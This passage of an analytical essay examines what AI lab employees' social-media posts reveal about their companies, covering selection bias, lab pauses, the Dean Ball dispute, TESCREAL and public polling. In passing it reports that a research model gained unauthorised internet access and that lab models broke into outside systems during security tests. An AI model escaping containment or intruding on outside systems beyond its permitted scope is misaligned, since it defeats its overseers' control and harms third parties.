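Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that, besides Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". But these three or four people selected themselves by speaking up, and they are a tiny part of a company with more than 5,000 employees.

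An invented example shows how misleading such a choice can be. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and 10% of them, or 500, are accelerationists. If 10% of the accelerationists post about AI, that makes 50 people. If only 1% of the other 4,500 post, that makes 45. A reader who finds all 95 posters and correctly identifies everyone's views will calculate

50 ÷ 95 ≈ 53%

The reader concludes that about half the lab is accelerationist, which is more than five times the true share, although nobody has lied. The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of accelerationists for each person who is not one:

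odds among posters = odds among staff × (accelerationists' posting rate ÷ others' posting rate)

In the example, the staff include one accelerationist for every nine others. Accelerationists are ten times as likely to post, so there are ten accelerationists for every nine others among those who post. To estimate the makeup of the staff from the posters, a reader needs to know how much more likely accelerationists are to post. Reading more posts does not provide that ratio, because posts do not show how many people in each group stay quiet.

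The error grows if accelerationists also post more often. If each of the 50 writes five posts a day and each of the other 45 writes one, accelerationists produce 250 of 295 posts, or about 85%. A reader who scrolls through X without counting accounts will base their impression on that 85%, even before the site's ranking favours the posts that attract the most attention.

The same selection effect could make a lab look full of doomers. After Coxon's thread, journalists were looking for worried employees, who also had more reason to speak.

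A staff survey avoids part of the problem because it also reaches people who never post. *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, compared its employees with American adults. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Confidence in AI's future capabilities therefore seems typical of Anthropic's staff, unless those who didn't respond were very different. The question wasn't about whether AI should develop faster, so the answers can't show how many employees are accelerationists.

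### Can employees move the company?

Employees can sometimes influence a lab's decisions. OpenAI's staff helped restore Sam Altman as CEO in 2023, and their questions in 2026 led the company to distance itself from Greg Brockman's super PAC. Calvin French-Owen's account of OpenAI also suggests that posts on X reach people who make decisions, although TechSpot used a stronger term than he did when it described the company's "obsession" with the site.

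In both cases, many employees wanted the same visible outcome at the same time. Decisions about how long to test a model or when to release it usually involve few people and no public campaign. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees warned their executives about loose monitoring and were told that testing had to keep up with the release schedule.

OpenAI also became faster and more commercial while many of its staff were uneasy. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI "placed a premium on speed" after ChatGPT, released plugins connecting the chatbot to the wider internet, and courted developers aggressively. The change gave many employees "whiplash". Anyone predicting OpenAI's course in 2023 from staff opinion would probably have expected more caution than the company showed.

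### Releases, pauses and written rules

A lab's attitude to risk includes how likely it thinks a disaster is and how much danger it will accept for what it hopes to gain. Outsiders may not be able to tell these apart from a single decision, because a lab that dismisses talk of extinction may train the same model at the same speed as one that takes the danger seriously but fears losing to a careless rival.

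Decisions are much better evidence of a lab's attitude to risk than posts, because they cost money and bind the whole company. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

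OpenAI's pauses suggest that it saw some danger, since it would otherwise have had little reason to delay its best models. But the September pause came after the company's containment had failed, so it is evidence of a weak precaution as well as a willingness to stop. The posts gave little warning of either pause. Yu Bai delightedly predicted an "avalanche" of mathematics less than three weeks before the August pause.

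Written safety rules are useful because a company uses them to state in advance what it will do, and outsiders can notice when it changes them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Yet in July a larger share of staff had signed the pacing petition at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google. Judged only by its employees, Anthropic would seem the most cautious of the three, but the rule change suggests that the company is less willing to pause alone.

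As evidence, disclosures and formal proposals fall somewhere between decisions and posts. OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Such an admission is more informative than a boast because it is embarrassing, though a company may also admit what its victim would soon reveal anyway. In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards scheme that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. His proposal is specific enough for outsiders to compare it with what Google's lobbyists do.

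Employees' posts can still reveal things that official documents leave out. For example, Hubinger said roughly this on X: Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. A company is unlikely to include that in a model announcement.

### Dean Ball and his employer

In July 2026, Dean Ball and his critics disagreed about how much an insider's job should count against what he writes. Ball had advised the White House on AI policy, and *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. OpenAI hired him that summer to lead Strategic Futures, a new team working on the company's policy and internal governance.

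Soon afterwards the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a powerful model whose weights it planned to publish. Ball wrote on X that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist", as Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported. He was applying the accelerationists' insult to something e/acc's founders supported. He also argued that a world dominated by such models could end in "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quoted these remarks and gave his OpenAI title.

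The biggest quarrel was over Ball's forecast that the Trump administration would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" for the companies that used them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, since OpenAI would benefit. Ball clarified that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

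Some coverage did not distinguish between predicting a policy and wanting it. *Debate on Open-Weight Models* reported that Ball "advocated" deliberate regulatory uncertainty, although the post it quoted began "I suspect that". Newcomer, a technology newsletter, wrote more cautiously that he "expected (wanted?)" it.

Ball said that hostility to him as an OpenAI employee had made his writing on X fruitless. Critics answered that his incentives deserved discounting.

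Ball was right that a sound argument remains sound whoever the speaker works for. Whether open weights slow progress depends partly on whether labs can still recover the cost of training when rivals give similar models away. Anyone can investigate that question, but readers who stop at Ball's job title never consider it. Reflexive hostility also makes the selection problem worse. If thoughtful employees decide posting is pointless, more of those who continue will be enthusiasts or people who enjoy a fight.

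Ball's critics have the better case where readers must take his word. His forecast drew on his knowledge of how the administration worked, which outsiders could not easily check. OpenAI also stood to gain if companies believed the forecast, because they might avoid Chinese models even if no agency ever acted. It was reasonable to be somewhat skeptical of him, but not to ignore him. Readers could check what he had written about open weights before OpenAI hired him. If he already held the same view, his salary explains little of it, although the company may have hired him partly because he agreed with it.

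Ball's employer also doesn't explain all the hostility. Sacks's question was about OpenAI's interests, but Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Ball AI's "supreme village idiot" and disputed his account of why government agencies had blocked Chinese AI. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, objected to the claim about deceleration itself, calling it "a stupid thing to say".

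The posts were also a poor guide to OpenAI's position. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI eventually signed a letter dated 24 July from companies that supported open-weight models. Signing a letter, like posting, takes fairly little effort, and the company may have wanted to repair the damage. But someone who had taken Ball's posts as company policy would have expected OpenAI to refuse.

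In October, OpenAI executive Dean Ball told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. His account is more believable because OpenAI gains little when an executive describes its industry this way, but he was also presenting himself as brave enough to object.

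### Is there an ideology behind the posts?

Some outsiders think the posts reveal a shared ideology. The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who proposed the term "TESCREAL" in 2023. *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, sets out their case. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but many of their members either hope that technology will transform humanity or carry it into space, or they give great weight to people who might live in the distant future.

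Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies overlap, share origins in twentieth-century eugenics, and together lead people to treat AGI as supremely important. On this view, accelerationists and doomers belong to one movement. Accelerationists promise a utopia, many doomers say that careful people must build AGI before careless ones do, and both groups keep building. Gebru and Torres say this pursuit distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination by biased systems, and excuses building "unscoped systems which are inherently unsafe". By "unscoped" they mean systems without a defined purpose to test them against.

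The theory explains why employees who fear extinction go on working at the labs, which puzzles many outsiders. It also fits some of the posts. OpenAI's @viemccoy imagined a galaxy shared with artificial superintelligences, and roon mixed talk of AGI with talk of gods. Karen Hao reached a similar conclusion about the two camps after interviewing people at OpenAI. Ball's "silent consensus" supports a weaker version, in which people in the industry believe AGI will come but don't share a philosophy.

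Critics object that the acronym TESCREAL groups very different people together. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, accused Gebru and Torres of treating separate philosophies as a "monolithic" movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though the acronym groups him with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who share some transhumanist aims but are on the political left, called the idea a left-wing conspiracy theory and argued that some of the seven philosophies contradict one another. The philosopher Seth Lazar called it "highly polemical" and said it left out much of the history of AI. Torres replied that polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

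Brennan and Habryka belong to communities that the theory attacks, so they have a stake in the answer, but their point about grouping does not depend on that. Many engineers probably joined OpenAI for the interesting work and extraordinary pay, and some will have picked up the vocabulary from colleagues. Outsiders cannot tell from Roon's post which kind of employee he is, let alone what the thousands who have never posted about AGI believe.

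Posts are also hard to use as evidence for this theory. If hope and fear both confirm the ideology, neither a hopeful nor a frightened post can help a reader decide whether the theory is true. Posts could count against it if many employees wrote that AGI was impossible or not worth building, but people who think so seldom apply to a company that is trying to build it. The petition is a better test. Gebru and Torres argue that both camps use imagined futures to justify unlimited development and deregulation, but more than a thousand employees asked the government to help make limits possible.

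Even if Gebru and Torres have traced the eugenic origins correctly, those origins do not show how dangerous AI is. A model can escape its makers' control regardless of the history of the people who predicted that it could.

### How one post reached the public

AI specialists, journalists, policymakers and the general public rarely see the same post in the same form. Specialists often know the writer and can recognise a running joke. They are a small but commercially valuable audience. Axios noted that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a live technology show popular with AI insiders, for a rumoured price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Journalists look for posts that would make a story, and policymakers mostly see the few that have made the news.

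Coxon's resignation reached all these audiences in about two days. He published his thread on Tuesday, 8 September 2026, alongside an exclusive in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. So the story did not spread through X alone. Colleagues who understood the technical background then confirmed parts of his account, which gave reporters a second reason to write.

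The report that PBS carried changed Coxon's wording. He had written that "the people building AI" believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The report said that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by then. "Some" was more accurate, since Coxon could not speak for everyone in the industry, but "threaten human life" is much vaguer than what he wrote. The OECD's database of AI incidents soon had an entry on the resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), with an AI-generated summary.

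Other politicians besides Bernie Sanders responded to the post. Within roughly 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. The post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). She wrote that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", but she offered this as her impression from covering AI every day, not as a measurement.

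The number of views a post gets is a poor guide to what it reveals about a lab. Jan Leike's resignation thread of May 2024 made a similar complaint about OpenAI and drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's timing was better because Americans had since turned against data centres, which they associated with rising electricity prices.

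Lichtenberg also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, which leads more people to repeat it. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one. He then wrote that more than 100 million accounts on X were showing that the public was ready to discuss extinction, a figure that counts every view as a supporter.

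### What the polls measure

Americans are more worried about AI than excited by it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adates from 24 to 28 September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Survey results can depend heavily on wording, so Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five found more negative views than positive ones.

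Polls on what Americans think about AI did not isolate the effect of lab employees' posts, so they do not show whether those employees deserve credit or blame for public concern. The same is true of the AP-NORC poll and the surveys that Roser compared. Two articles did link public concern to the AI industry's own statements. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented a poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) suggested that most Americans were accepting AI leaders' claims that their technology could destroy humanity.

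Much of the worry is also older than the posts. Pew Research Center has asked the same question since 2021.

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was becoming well known, and then barely changed through three years of slogans, hints and resignations. But Pew ran its 2026 survey in June, before the petition and Coxon's thread, so it could not have measured their effect.

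Later polls do not fill that gap. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Eleven months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The 20-point difference does not show a rise, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported growing worry two weeks after Coxon's thread, but by then people had also heard about the Hugging Face break-in, calls for caution from lab leaders and the fight over data centres.

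Many people have their own reasons to worry about AI, which have little to do with extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Few Americans are likely to follow lab employees closely. Half of the adults surveyed in April 2026 for Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* were not familiar with Anthropic's chief executive, who is far better known than his staff.

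Insiders and the public also differ in what they expect from AI. In figures Stanford HAI (2026) compiled, 73% of AI experts were positive about its effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. A post about automating research may therefore seem like good news to the writer's colleagues but a threat to a stranger who sees it in a news report.

No published experiment appears to have tested how posts by AI lab employees affect trust in their companies. Researchers could do this fairly easily by randomly showing people a cheerful post, a worried post or neither, telling only some of them who employs the writer, and then asking how much they trust the writer and the company.

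An older experiment suggests asking separately about readers' trust in a lab employee and their trust in the company. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people arguments attributed to a convicted criminal. He was much more persuasive when he called for tougher courts than for gentler ones, because he seemed to be arguing against his own interest. A lab employee who admits that the company has no plan may gain credibility in the same way, in which case readers would trust the employee more and the company less.
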